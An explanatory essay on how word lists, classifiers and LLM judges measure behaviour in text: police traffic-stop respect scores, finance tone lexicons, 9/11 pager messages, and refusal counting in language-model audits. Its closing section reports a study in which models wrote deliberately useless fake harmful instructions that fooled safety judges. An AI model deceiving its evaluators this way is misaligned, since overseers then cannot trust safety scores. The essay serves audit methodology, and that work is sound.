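# How keyword and classifier measures of language are gamed, and what that means for auditing people and AI systems

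## How words are turned into a measure of behaviour

Much of what people do, and nearly all of what a chatbot does, is talk or write. Regulators, researchers and employers who want to check this behaviour on a large scale cannot read or listen to all of it, so they have software count words or sort passages into categories, and they treat the totals as a measure of the behaviour. This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but people can learn which words count, and training a language model against a score can push it towards words that score well. A change in wording that improves the score without a matching change in behaviour counts as gaming.

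Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the chain's owner was trying out the devices in 500 US restaurants. Among other things, the system can track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and report this to managers. The company said it was not scoring individuals and that the key words were only one signal among many.

Researchers have long counted words to learn about whoever produced them. *How we do things with words* (Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues, 2019), a guide to measuring social concepts in text, cites a 1963 study in which Mosteller and Wallace used the frequency of function words to investigate who wrote *The Federalist Papers*. In the 1960s Philip Stone and colleagues at Harvard built the General Inquirer, a program that looked up the words of a text in a stored dictionary and counted the categories it found. LIWC (Linguistic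 Inquiry and Word Count), which the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues developed in the 1990s, works on the same principle. Nguyen and colleagues note that such ready-made dictionaries have often been well validated but may need checking again in a new domain. They also count transparency among the strengths of dictionaries. Anyone can read the word list, which helps auditors but can also help those being audited to game the measure.

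### One traffic stop, tagged three ways

A construct is the quality an auditor wants to know about, such as respect, pessimism or refusal. No instrument records respect directly, so the auditor has to define it and then choose something countable to stand in for it. A tag is the label that a measure attaches to a stretch of speech or text. Tags can come from a lexicon (also called a dictionary), which is a fixed word list whose matches the software counts. They can also come from a classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, or from an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to give the tag or score.

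In a traffic stop, the construct might be the officer's respect for the driver. The officer opens with "I stopped you because you- you ran that stop sign". The driver says she is late for work. The officer answers "I hear you", writes a warning, and ends with "drive safe". The driver and the sequence are made up, but the officer's lines are real and come from different places in *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training* (Camp, Voigt and colleagues, 2024), a study of stops in Oakland, California.

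Camp and colleagues used lexicons to detect three things that an Oakland training course had recommended to officers: concern for the driver's safety, reassurance, and formal titles such as "sir". The lexicons tag "Drive safe" as concern but miss "I hear you", which the research assistants who rechecked the transcripts counted as reassurance. The team had no word list for explaining the stop, because officers can bring up an offence in too many ways ("What's the hurry?" is one), so graduate students coded that part by hand. A lexicon also does not account for who is talking to whom. It tags "dude" and "bro" as informal titles, which count against the officer, yet some Oakland officers told the researchers that they used informal titles to build rapport with Black drivers.

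An earlier Oakland study, *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017), used a trained measure. Seventy people rated 414 officer utterances on how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial they were, with at least ten ratings for each utterance. The team reduced the five ratings to two components, Respect and Formality. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts each component from counts of linguistic features such as apologies, thanks, titles and hesitations, and applied it to 36,738 utterances. The regression produces a score, which needs a cut-off to become a tag. The team used the top and bottom tenths to define the most and least respectful utterances.

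In the example stop, "drive safe" raises this score. The stumble in "you- you" lowers it, because disfluencies carry a negative weight in the model. An officer who stammers while giving a good explanation therefore gets a lower score for respect. The weights come from human ratings, and the model's predictions were about as close to the average rating as one rater's judgement was to the others' (a typical error of 0.840 against 0.842). But the features explained only about a quarter of the variance in the Respect ratings, and the model uses text alone, without tone of voice or facial expressions.

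An LLM judge needs no list of features. With the whole transcript in the prompt, it can connect "I hear you" with the driver's complaint a moment earlier. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) gave a language model transcripts of Los Angeles stops and had it predict the rating, from 1 to 5, that a particular annotator had given, along with that annotator's reasons. The model did poorly without further training, and fine-tuning it on the annotators' own answers helped a great deal. The team also had to screen out machine-written explanations that credited people with warmth or empathy that the annotator had not mentioned. If an LLM judge misreads the example stop, it will therefore probably make the opposite mistake from the lexicon and credit a brisk officer with kindness. The model in the main test had seven billion parameters,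 which is small for 2026, and a stronger judge may well do better.

The accuracy of any of these measures is its agreement with a particular set of human labels, and those labels depend on who the annotators are. In the same Los Angeles data, annotators with police experience and annotators with a record of arrest or imprisonment both rated officers about half a point more respectful than residents with neither background did. The arrest-or-imprisonment group had only two people, so the size of its gap deserves little weight. Nguyen and colleagues make the more general point that social and cultural concepts have no absolute ground truth.

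### From error rates to a measured rate

To learn how far a tag deserves trust, an auditor has people label a batch of items by hand and compares their labels with the measure's. That batch is the validation sample, and it yields three numbers:

- Recall is the share of true cases that the measure catches. Medical statisticians call it sensitivity.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.
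- The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the measure wrongly flags. One minus this rate is specificity.

Researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. The Oakland lexicons scored 0.99 for formal titles, 0.89 for concern and 0.75 for reassurance. The low reassurance score was largely due to phrases like "I hear you".

An audit usually wants a rate more than it wants any single tag: what share of stops contained reassurance, or what share of a chatbot's answers were refusals. Write p for the true rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. The cases make up a share p of all items, and the measure catches r of them. The non-cases make up the remaining 1 − p, and the measure wrongly flags f of those. The measured rate m is the sum:

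m = r·p + f·(1 − p)

In an invented example, officers reassured the driver in 600 of 1,000 stops, and a lexicon used to detect reassurance has a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.10. It flags 420 of the 600 real cases and 40 of the 400 others, 460 in all. The measured rate is therefore 46%, 14 points below the true rate of 60%, even though precision is high at 91% (420 of 460).

If the auditor knows r and f, a little algebra undoes the damage. Subtract f from both sides, divide by r − f, and the true rate comes back:

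p = (m − f) / (r − f)

Here that is (0.46 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula to LLM judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The formula also appears as "adjusted count" in *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), an audit of authoritarian attitudes in language models.

The direction of the error depends on how common the behaviour is. Misses lower the measured rate and false flags raise it, and when the behaviour is rarer there are more non-cases to flag by mistake. In a department where officers reassure drivers in only 100 of 1,000 stops, the same lexicon flags 70 real cases and 90 false ones. The measured rate is then 16% against a true 10%, and precision falls to 44%. The two errors cancel at a true rate of 25%, below which this lexicon overestimates the rate and above which it underestimates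 it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same crossover for LLM labels on policy-violating content.

The score also understates differences between groups. The two imaginary departments differ by 50 points in reality but by only 30 on the score. As long as r and f are the same in both departments, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by r − f, which statisticians call Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a small J also makes the inversion unreliable, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small errors in m, r or f.

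The arithmetic fails almost completely when the behaviour is very rare or the measure's recall is very low. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that when the true rate is near one in a thousand, any measure that isn't nearly perfect produces more false flags than there are true cases. With 100 cases in 100,000 reports, a false positive rate of 1% yields 999 false flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that checked automated customer-transaction agents and had a recall of around 0.2. When a judge like that flags nothing, the true rate could be almost anything. When it flags one conversation turn in ten, the real share of faulty turns might lie between 29% and 56%, though the paper offers this range only as a rough illustration.

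### Error, drift and gaming

The formula treats r and f as fixed, but they belong to a particular measure on particular material and may not hold for new material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper make the same point. On a validation sample built around AI-written reviews, the judge caught 61 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. The study assumes that the same error rates hold for pairs of human-written comments, and calls this assumption plausible but untested.

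A score can mislead because the measure had errors from the start. The reassurance lexicon missed "I hear you" on its first day, when nobody was trying to game it. This is the easiest kind of error to manage. If r and f stay constant and r is larger than f, the score understates the differences between departments but still ranks them correctly, and a validation sample shows how much the differences are understated.

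Drift is a change in how people or models speak that makes the old r and f wrong, even though no one is trying to change the score. Nguyen and colleagues describe a collection of expert-labelled tweets in which one of the strongest signs of sexism was the name of an Australian television show, because people often posted sexist comments about its contestants. A classifier trained on those tweets would detect less sexism once the show went off the air, whether or not sexism had declined.

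Gaming, unlike drift, is aimed at the score. It takes two forms: avoidance, which means dropping words that count against you, and stuffing, which means adding words that count for you. An officer who stops saying "bro" but still treats people with contempt is practising avoidance. A cashier who mutters "welcome, please, thank you" into the headset between orders is stuffing. Avoidance lowers the recall of a measure of bad conduct, and stuffing raises the false positive rate of a measure of good conduct. Drift can move a score either way, but gaming moves it in the direction the measured party wants. Genuine improvement moves it in the same direction, so the score alone cannot distinguish improvement from gaming.

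### Words that indicate conduct and words that are part of it

Whether new wording is gaming depends a good deal on the kind of word being replaced. The word "restatement" in a company's filing indicates that the company has had to correct accounts it published earlier. If a lawyer substitutes a gentler term, those accounts are just as wrong as before, because the word only describes the conduct and isn't part of it.

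Saying "thank you" to a customer is different, because it is part of the courtesy that the auditor wants to measure. Linguists call such utterances speech acts, and Camp and colleagues describe the behaviours in the Oakland training in those terms, as language that performs a social action. An officer who starts telling drivers why he stopped them only because he was trained to has still told them. If a headset gets cashiers to thank customers more often, it would be odd to call the whole increase a measurement error, because more customers have been thanked.

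It would be just as odd to call all of it an improvement, since thanks can be sullen and a word count does not capture tone. Camp and colleagues treat it as an open question how far officers' language matches drivers' impressions. The interpretation also depends on what the auditor wants to measure. A count of "thank you" directly measures whether staff thank customers, but it is only an indicator of whether customers leave feeling welcome, and a weaker one once all staff are ordered to say it.

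A single score can mix both kinds. The model that Voigt and colleagues built raises an officer's score for apologies and thanks, which are part of treating someone respectfully. It lowers the score for disfluencies, which the researchers included as likely signs of an anxious officer. They noted that disfluencies were different in character from the politeness features and that the study's results held without them. An officer who learned the model's weights could raise his score by apologising for the delay or by rehearsing his lines until he no longer stammered, though the rehearsal would do nothing for the driver.

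## Word lists and classifiers compared with human judgement of human language

Researchers have tested several measures of language on text and speech from people who did not know how their words would be scored, so gaming cannot explain the errors they found.

### Negative words in company reports

The General Inquirer's word lists came from psychology and sociology, and finance researchers later used the Harvard list of negative words to measure how pessimistic a company sounded. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) tested that list on 50,115 annual reports (10-Ks) that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008, about 2.5 billion words in total. Loughran and McDonald counted every match with the listed words and their inflected forms. By their classification, 73.8% of the matches were words that are not typically negative in a financial document, so the list's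 word-level precision was about 26%.

"Tax" was the most frequent match, with 4.83% of the total, and "liability" and "liabilities" together made up another 4%. These words can be negative in everyday speech, as when a long wait taxes your patience or an unreliable colleague is a liability, but in an annual report they are accounting terms. A profitable company pays tax, and its balance sheet lists liabilities however well the business is doing. "Vice" mostly refers to vice-presidents, and "board" to the directors. Seven words (tax, costs, loss, capital, cost, expense and expenses) accounted for more than a quarter of all the "negative" matches, and of these Loughran and McDonald would keep only "loss". They judged each word that occurs in at least 5% of the reports by how a financial document would most likely use it. The 73.8% therefore reflects two experts' view of typical usage rather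 than a reading of each passage.

A word like "costs" turns up everywhere, so it adds noise and pulls any correlation with the score towards zero. "Mine" does more harm because it is concentrated in one industry. It made up over 25% of the negative matches in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines. Similarly, "cancer" was the tenth most common negative word among drug makers. An auditor who used this list to rank companies by pessimism would mark some of them down for naming their line of business.

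Loughran and McDonald wrote a replacement list of 2,337 words, about half of which are also on the inflected Harvard list. The additions include "felony", "litigation" and "restated". They then tested both lists against share prices, expecting shares to do worse in the four days from the filing date if a report was gloomier. With the Harvard list, the relationship was 1.35 standard errors from zero, a result chance could easily produce, and with the new list it was 2.64.

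Share prices are a weak check on tone, though. Even with company size, trading volume and other controls included, the regressions explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns. The new list's advantage also disappeared under a standard weighting scheme (tf.idf) that plays down words which occur very often or in nearly every document. The two lists then did about equally well, at 3.16 and 3.11 standard errors. Most of the Harvard list's weakness seems to come from a small number of very common words, so an auditor can remove much of it by reweighting words instead of writing a new list.

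Four years later, in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, Loughran and McDonald (2015) examined Diction, a text-analysis program that accounting and finance researchers often use to gauge tone. They estimated that about 83% of the program's optimistic words and 70% of its pessimistic words in a large sample of annual reports were likely misclassified. The optimistic words include "respect", "security", "power" and "authority", but in a filing "security" often means a share or a bond. "Not" and "no" make up over 45% of the pessimistic count, so writing "no customer defaulted" makes a company's report score as more pessimistic. Loughran and McDonald have a stake in this result, since they conclude that their own list does better. They also tested only business documents, and Diction may well do better on other kinds of text.

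### An angry pager

Loughran and McDonald left the tables and exhibits out of their counts because these contain so much template language. For example, most annual reports since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act have attached a standard certificate containing words such as "untrue", "omit" and "fraud". A well-known study of the attacks of 11 September 2001 had much the same problem, but the researchers did not notice it.

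The psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff used LIWC to analyze messages that Americans' pagers received on 9/11. *Sadness, fear, anger* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2010) announced their finding that Americans grew angrier as the day went on. Cynthia Pury, a psychologist who studies courage, downloaded the same messages to look for signs of it. She opened them in Excel, which shows messages line by line, whereas LIWC gives only totals, and quickly noticed one message repeating thousands of times, according to *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought* (Association for Psychological Science).

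In *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, Pury (2011) searched 280,074 text messages and found 16,624 anger words. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) came from near-identical alerts, marked "CRITICAL", that were sent to a single pager to request a computer reboot. LIWC counts "critical" as an anger word because people use it to describe harsh remarks.

The alerts alone limited the measure's precision to at most 64%. They also distorted the trend, because they made up a growing share of the traffic. They began at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. about 46 were arriving every five minutes while total message traffic was falling. The measured rate of anger would therefore have risen even if people's anger had stayed flat. A constant share of false matches would have raised the measured level of anger without changing the trend, but the false positive rate rose during the day, so no single correction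 for the whole day could have removed the distortion. The correlation between time of day and anger words per message was 0.84 with the alerts and 0.20 without them.

Part of the original finding survives. Once Pury had removed the alerts, the average number of anger words per message doubled from 0.019 before the first attack to 0.039 after it, then stayed roughly level for the rest of the day. The textbook *Bit by Bit*, in its section *Dirty*, slightly overstates the correction when it describes the apparent increase as completely eliminated. Within days, Back and his colleagues accepted that the alerts had distorted the anger result but maintained that the results for sadness and anxiety stood, according to Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*.

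An ordinary validation sample could easily have missed this. The alerts made up only about 2% of all messages, so a random batch of 200 would have contained around four of them. But they accounted for more than a third of the anger words, so if the team had read fifty matches from across the day, it would have seen the same reboot notice about eighteen times. Pury similarly recommends reading samples of each key word in context and looking for false positives that repeat.

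### Emotion words and what people feel

Even after machine-written messages are removed, whether people's words show what they feel is still an open question. A lot of research assumes they do. In *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*, Warren (2019) gives the example of a study that found more positive words in morning tweets, which was taken to mean that most people are in a better mood in the morning.

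To test the link, researchers need a separate record of how people felt. Sun, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, had 185 people wear a small audio recorder and report their positive and negative emotions four times a day for a week. The team could then compare each person's speech in happier and unhappier moments, which avoids mistaking an effusive person for a happy one. An earlier conference version, *Tracking Within-Person Emotion Fluctuations through Everyday Spoken Language* (Sun, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018), covered 176 people and 1,530 observations. The team concluded that the results call into question whether LIWC's emotion dictionaries measure the emotions people experience. They saw more promise in the full range of everyday words, though only as a source of hypotheses.

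In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) also challenged the assumption that the emotion words in a Facebook post accurately reflect how its writer feels. They had human raters judge the emotion in the posts and compared those judgements with the word counts.

That comparison separates how a post comes across to a reader from how the writer felt, which are easy to confuse. Human ratings can validate a measure of the first, but the auditor needs to ask the writers about the second, and self-reports also contain errors. Which one matters depends on the audit. An employer who wants to know whether staff sound friendly can reasonably rely on listeners' ratings, but a health agency that wants to know whether a town is depressed cannot.

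### A measure fitted to human ratings

Voigt and colleagues wanted to measure the first kind of construct, how respectful an officer sounds, and they built their measure from ratings of respect instead of an existing word list. They drew 414 utterances from 981 Oakland traffic stops in April 2014, keeping only exchanges of at least fifteen words, with at least five from the officer. Each rater scored sixty utterances on four-point scales. Raters read the officer's words and whatever the driver had said just before, with names and places disguised and no mention of the driver's race or gender.

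The raters agreed fairly well. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 across the five scales. Alpha rises with the number of raters, so these values apply to the pooled judgement of about ten people, and alpha for any two of them would have been lower.

The five scales overlapped heavily, since people who found an officer polite usually found him friendly too. A principal component analysis, which identifies the few dimensions that account for most of the variation, attributed 71.3% of the variance to Respect and 21.9% to Formality. The regression used logarithms of the feature counts, so that a third "sorry" adds less than the first. The team added features one at a time and kept those that noticeably improved the fit.

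For Respect, the resulting model's typical error matched a single human rater's. For Formality, the model's error was clearly larger, at 0.882 against 0.764 for a single rater. Both results probably understate the model's error somewhat, because the team measured the fit on the same 414 utterances it had used to choose and weight the features.

A measure that is about as good as one rater and explains a quarter of the variance is a poor basis for judging a single remark. Random errors largely cancel out in averages over thousands of remarks, and Voigt and colleagues present the method as a way to measure trends across a department. Errors that consistently favoured one group of drivers would not cancel out, but the study has a safeguard against them that the word-list studies lack. The human raters, who did not know the drivers' race, had already scored officers' language towards Black drivers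 0.23 points lower on the four-point scale for respect. The model then found a gap in the same direction across the whole month of stops, after allowing for the officer's race, any search and the outcome of the stop.

### Errors that differ between speakers

A measure that makes more mistakes with one group's speech than with another's can distort any comparison between them. If officers say "bro" mostly to Black drivers, and those drivers hear it as friendly, a tag that counts the word as disrespect is wrong more often in their stops than in other drivers' stops.

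The same thing can happen with dialect. Suppose a classifier for abusive posts has a recall of 80% in each of two dialects, but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts in the first and 15% in the second, because the second uses words that would be insults in the first. If 10% of posts in each dialect are abusive, the measured rates are 12.5% and 21.5%, and the nine-point gap comes entirely from the difference in false positives.

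Correcting the rates with an overall error rate widens the false gap between the dialects. An auditor who pools equal numbers of posts from both dialects into one validation sample will find a false positive rate of 10%. Putting that figure into the correction formula gives estimates of 3.6% and 16.4%, a false gap of almost thirteen points. Both estimates return to 10% only if the auditor uses a separate validation sample for each dialect.

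With recorded speech, an earlier step can also fail: working out who is talking. Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues (2025), in *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing*, studied day-long recordings from microphones worn by 217 young children. Researchers use such recordings to learn how much speech children hear and produce, and software assigns each stretch of speech to the child, another child, a woman or a man. The team checked two programs, the commercial LENA system and the open-source alternative VTC, against human annotations of 6,638 fifteen-second clips.

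In the human annotations, the amount of speech from the child wearing the microphone was uncorrelated with the amount from other children (−0.01). The correlation was 0.07 with LENA's tags and 0.39 with VTC's. Both programs often confuse one child with another, so when a brother talks, some of his speech is counted as the wearer's. The two counts then rise together even though the children's behaviour is unrelated. Gautheron and colleagues point out that this can happen even when each count on its own tracks human judgement well. An auditor could separately validate counts of officers' and drivers' polite words and still find a correlation between them that comes from mixing up the speakers.

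The mistakes also made a real effect look smaller. According to both programs' raw tags, children without siblings heard about 40% less speech from other children than children with siblings did. The team thought this difference was implausibly small, since siblings should be by far the main source of such speech in these families. They used about 28 hours of human annotation to build a statistical model of each program's confusions, and when they corrected the counts with it, the difference rose to about 67%. The corrected counts from both programs also showed that children with siblings hear roughly 20% less speech from adults, which VTC's raw tags had not shown clearly.

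Even with the model, the programs still disagreed about how much more children talk in recordings where adults talk more. The model also assumes that the confusion rates do not depend on things like the child's age. The team found no clear sign that they do, but had too little annotated audio to build such differences into the model. The human annotations are far from perfect too, since annotators may also credit a loud voice to the child wearing the microphone. A newer version of VTC makes far fewer mistakes, so the exact figures are dated, but a better program can still confuse speakers.

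Voigt and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by paying professional transcribers to listen to the audio, watch the video and mark who was speaking. An employer who runs software on live headset audio has no such transcriber, so the software could count a customer's "thank you" as the cashier's.

### Before and after the measure is known

The checks on companies, pager users and police officers all used language from people who did not know the scoring rule. Company reports come closest to an exception, because managers have always known that investors read them for tone. Loughran and McDonald found few positive words they could trust, since writers tend to describe bad news with positive words ("did not benefit"), which software cannot easily detect. But their list did not yet exist when the reports were written, so managers could not have known which words it would include.

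The two authors expected this to change. They considered using share prices to pick out a short list of the most damaging words, but decided against it because managers who knew of such a list would systematically avoid its words. They meant their long list to make avoidance harder. Their data could not test whether it would, because every report in the sample dates from before the list came out. Testing that requires reports filed afterwards.

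The same limit applies to the Oakland model. Its weights reflect correlations in the speech of officers recorded in April 2014, three years before the team released its code and trained models for anyone to run on any text. Those officers had no reason to think about how a model would score them. An officer who apologised may also have been considerate in other ways that the raters picked up from the rest of the sentence, and some of that effect may have been attributed to the apology. If a department orders every officer to apologise, an apology will no longer indicate that the officer is considerate in other ways, but the model will still score it the same.

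Voigt and colleagues suggest that analysing footage could inform police training and also measure its effects. If a department used this model for both, it would be scoring officers on what they had been trained to say. It could not tell from the 2014 agreement figures whether drivers were getting more respect or only more of the phrases the model scores highly. The department would need new human ratings of what officers say after the training. In the original exercise, seventy people read sixty exchanges each, or 4,200 readings, a modest amount of work compared with transcribing 183 hours of video.

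## Keyword matching and classifiers compared with human judgement of model outputs

Auditors of language models often want to know how frequently a model refuses users' requests. They need to count refusals correctly to test both for safety, where a model should refuse harmful requests such as help with a burglary, and for over-caution, where it wrongly refuses harmless ones such as help with a dinner party.

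The simplest way to count refusals is with a lexicon. Software searches each response for a few dozen phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". It tags the response as a refusal if it finds one and counts it as compliance if it finds none. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether models comply with harmful requests, comes with a list of 31 such phrases.

Keyword matching spread because it costs almost nothing, needs no second model and gives the same result every time. It also suits models that learned in training to decline requests in stock wording. An LLM judge needs a model call for every response, and the cost adds up when an audit covers dozens of models.

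### A phrase list checked against two readers

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, audited 32 models and collected about 20,000 responses to dangerous biology requests. To choose a measure, they drew 200 responses from across the models and had two people label each one as a refusal or compliance. The two readers agreed on 90.5% and settled the rest by discussion, which resulted in 94 refusals and 106 compliant responses.

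The team then compared three measures with those labels: HarmBench's phrase list, OpenAI's GPT-4o prompted as a judge, and the SORRY-Bench judge, a smaller open model that its developers had fine-tuned on human refusal labels. The phrase list caught 53 of the 94 refusals, a recall of 56.4%. It wrongly flagged only 4 of the 106 compliant responses, so its precision was 93.0%. In all, it flagged 28.5% of the 200 responses as refusals, compared with 47% for the human labels.

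| Measure | Refusals caught (of 94) | Compliant responses wrongly flagged (of 106) | Measured refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench phrases | 53 | 4 | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 84 | 2 | 43.0% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 13 | 50.0% |
| Human labels | 94 | 0 | 47.0% |

Most of the 41 missed refusals used indirect language that matches none of the list's 31 phrases. An auditor who spot-checks only the flagged responses will find that nearly all of them are refusals, and may conclude that the list works. The missed refusals are among the 143 responses that the list tagged as compliant, and make up 29% of them.

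In a study of attacks on a model's safeguards, every missed refusal counts as a successful attack. On this sample, the success rate would be 71.5% using the phrase list and 53% using the human labels. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample contains only 94 refusals. The list's recall could plausibly be between about 46% and 66%, which is poor even at the top of the range.

### Why the phrases did better elsewhere

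A second comparison found much closer agreement with human judgement. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs. Three of the researchers labelled each response. On the 401 responses where all three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, 96.3%.

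Agreement can be high merely because refusals are rare. If only a fifth of the responses that Quan and colleagues checked had been refusals, the same phrase list with the same error rates would have agreed with people on 88% of them instead of 77.5%. But rarity does not explain the 90.0% agreement on XSTest. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.80 for phrase matching on XSTest and 0.54 in Quan and colleagues' study. Agreement of 90.0% is consistent with a kappa of 0.80 only if roughly half of the XSTest responses were refusals, about the same share as in the sample of 200.

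Leaving out disputed responses also inflates a measure's agreement with human judgement. Joad and colleagues left out 49 of them when they calculated the 90.0%, whereas Quan and colleagues kept the 19 responses on which their two readers first disagreed. Even if the phrase list got all 19 wrong, dropping them would raise its agreement only to about 86%.

The rest of the difference probably comes from wording, although the two teams may also have used different phrase lists. The 200 responses came from 32 models, released by many developers between 2023 and 2026, and these models do not all refuse in the same way. One might write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", while another might write "A pharmacist would be the right person to ask", which is also a refusal but contains none of the usual phrases.

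This makes comparisons between models risky. Suppose two models each refuse 50 of 100 harmful requests. The keyword list catches 48 of the first model's refusals, because nearly all of them open with an apology, but only 20 of the second model's, because that model usually changes the subject. The measured rates are 48% and 20%, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the first model refuses more than twice as often.

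The same thing can happen between versions of one model. If a developer's next release refuses requests in less formulaic language, the measured refusal rate falls even though the model refuses as often as before. This drift can be unintended, since the developer might have softened the wording only to make the model more pleasant to use, without expecting the measured rate to change.

### Errors that classifiers and judges make

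A classifier or an LLM judge reads the whole response, so it can recognise an indirect refusal. On the sample of 200, GPT-4o's labels matched the final human labels 94.0% of the time, more often than the two readers had initially matched each other. The SORRY-Bench judge matched the final labels 90.0% of the time. Quan and colleagues chose it because it agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other and ran on a single graphics card.

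Such a judge's error rates still depend on what it is judging. The SORRY-Bench judge wrongly flagged 13 of 106 compliant responses as refusals, a false positive rate of about 12%. If that rate held for every model, no model's measured refusal rate could fall much below 12%. In the main audit, however, 20 of the 32 models had measured rates under 5%, including ten with rates of exactly zero. The false flags must therefore be concentrated in certain models or kinds of response. An auditor who applied the usual correction formula to those ten models, using the error rates from the validation sample, would get a refusal rate of about −15%.

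Partly helpful responses are hard for both people and classifiers to label. When a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, a model in the XSTest comparison asked about the friend's tastes. When asked about bed bugs, it said that it couldn't give specific pest control advice and then offered general information. WildGuard labelled both responses as refusals, while the human annotators were divided.

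WildGuard matched the majority of the annotators on 89.5% of all 450 responses. It matched them on 96.3% of the undisputed responses, so it must have matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed ones. It also matched one of the three annotators on 94.9% of responses, more often than either of the other two matched that annotator (89.7%).

Joad and colleagues regard these cases as ambiguous rather than as systematic classifier errors. That seems fair for any single response. But if WildGuard usually labels such responses as refusals, a model that often asks clarifying questions will get a higher refusal rate than most people would give it.

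Judges can also mistake a cautious answer for a refusal, as happened tens of thousands of times in one large study. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The models were supposed to answer with a number on a scale. The team looked for refusals first with regular expressions (text search patterns) and then with a small LLM judge of four billion parameters.

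Three people reviewed 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals and found a real answer in 136 (27.2%). They agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.976). This may be because their question was narrower, since it is easier to say whether a text contains an answer than whether it amounts to a refusal.

The team also wrote a rule-based screen to find mislabelled responses and tested it on the same 500. The annotators agreed that 123 of the 138 responses it flagged were mislabelled, and disputed none of the 345 it classed as clear refusals. Of all 218,901 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals, the screen flagged 79,818 (36.5%) as probably not refusals. If the annotators' confirmation rate holds for the full set, about 71,000 of those were answers.

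The screen had flagged only 27.6% of the 500. A simple random sample of that size would very rarely differ from the full set by nine points, so the responses that people checked were probably cleaner than the rest. The check also covered only responses that the judge had labelled as refusals, so it measures the judge's precision. Estimating the judge's recall would require a separate sample of responses labelled as answers.

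Zahraei and colleagues describe three kinds of response that misled the judge. Some included a disclaimer about having no survey data but still gave an estimate. In others, the model answered as an AI assistant instead of in the role assigned in the prompt, such as a resident of a particular country. A third group included a disclaimer that the model could not offer personal opinions, immediately followed by the requested number as an illustration. In all three, the judge gave more weight to the hedge than to the answer.

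These errors had little effect on the study's average result but a large effect on the results for two models. The study measured how much more often models refuse sensitive questions than harmless ones. Correcting the labels reduced that difference from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points on average across the 26 models. For FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic-language model that tends to write long, hedged replies, the difference fell from 20.5 points to 1.9, and for Aya-Expanse-8B it fell from 27.3 to 11.6. An auditor who validated the judge only on pooled data could reasonably have trusted the average while badly misjudging FANAR.

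*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found, in a check on ten prompts across 20 systems, that regular expressions counted templated disclaimers in otherwise harmless answers as refusals, while smaller open judge models tended to miss indirect refusals. A phrase list can therefore overestimate refusals in some models and underestimate them in others.

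### Answers that only sound harmful

A measure that separates refusals from answers perfectly can still give a wrong estimate of how much harm a model would do. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines responses that look like dangerous instructions but contain deliberate mistakes that make them useless. In one example, the model QwQ-32B explained how to synthesise two chemicals that do not exist.

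The researchers instructed more than 80 models to write such fakes in reply to plainly harmful requests. They removed responses in which a model refused even to pretend, and gave the rest to eight established judges of harmful output. Models well below the frontier could fool the judges consistently. Fakes from more capable models tended to get higher harmfulness scores, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled all eight judges.

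Two of the judges, StrongReject and HarmScore, are designed to separate a model's willingness to answer from the accuracy of its answers, but neither could tell the fakes from genuinely harmful responses. Llama Guard did best of the eight, but the researchers attribute this to its known tendency to miss harmful content, so the result is no reason to prefer it. None of the judges used a model stronger than GPT-5-mini. A 2026 judge may well catch more fakes, although newer models may also write more convincing ones.

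Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, gives fake answers to 30 and gives real help with 10. A perfect refusal classifier would count 60 refusals. A harm judge that accepts the fakes as real would count 40 harmful answers, four times the true number. A model that also refused the 30 requests that got fake answers would look much safer, even though an attacker would get the same amount of working information from both. The misleading wording lowers the model's safety score, so this is not gaming, but someone could deliberately use the same weakness to raise a score.

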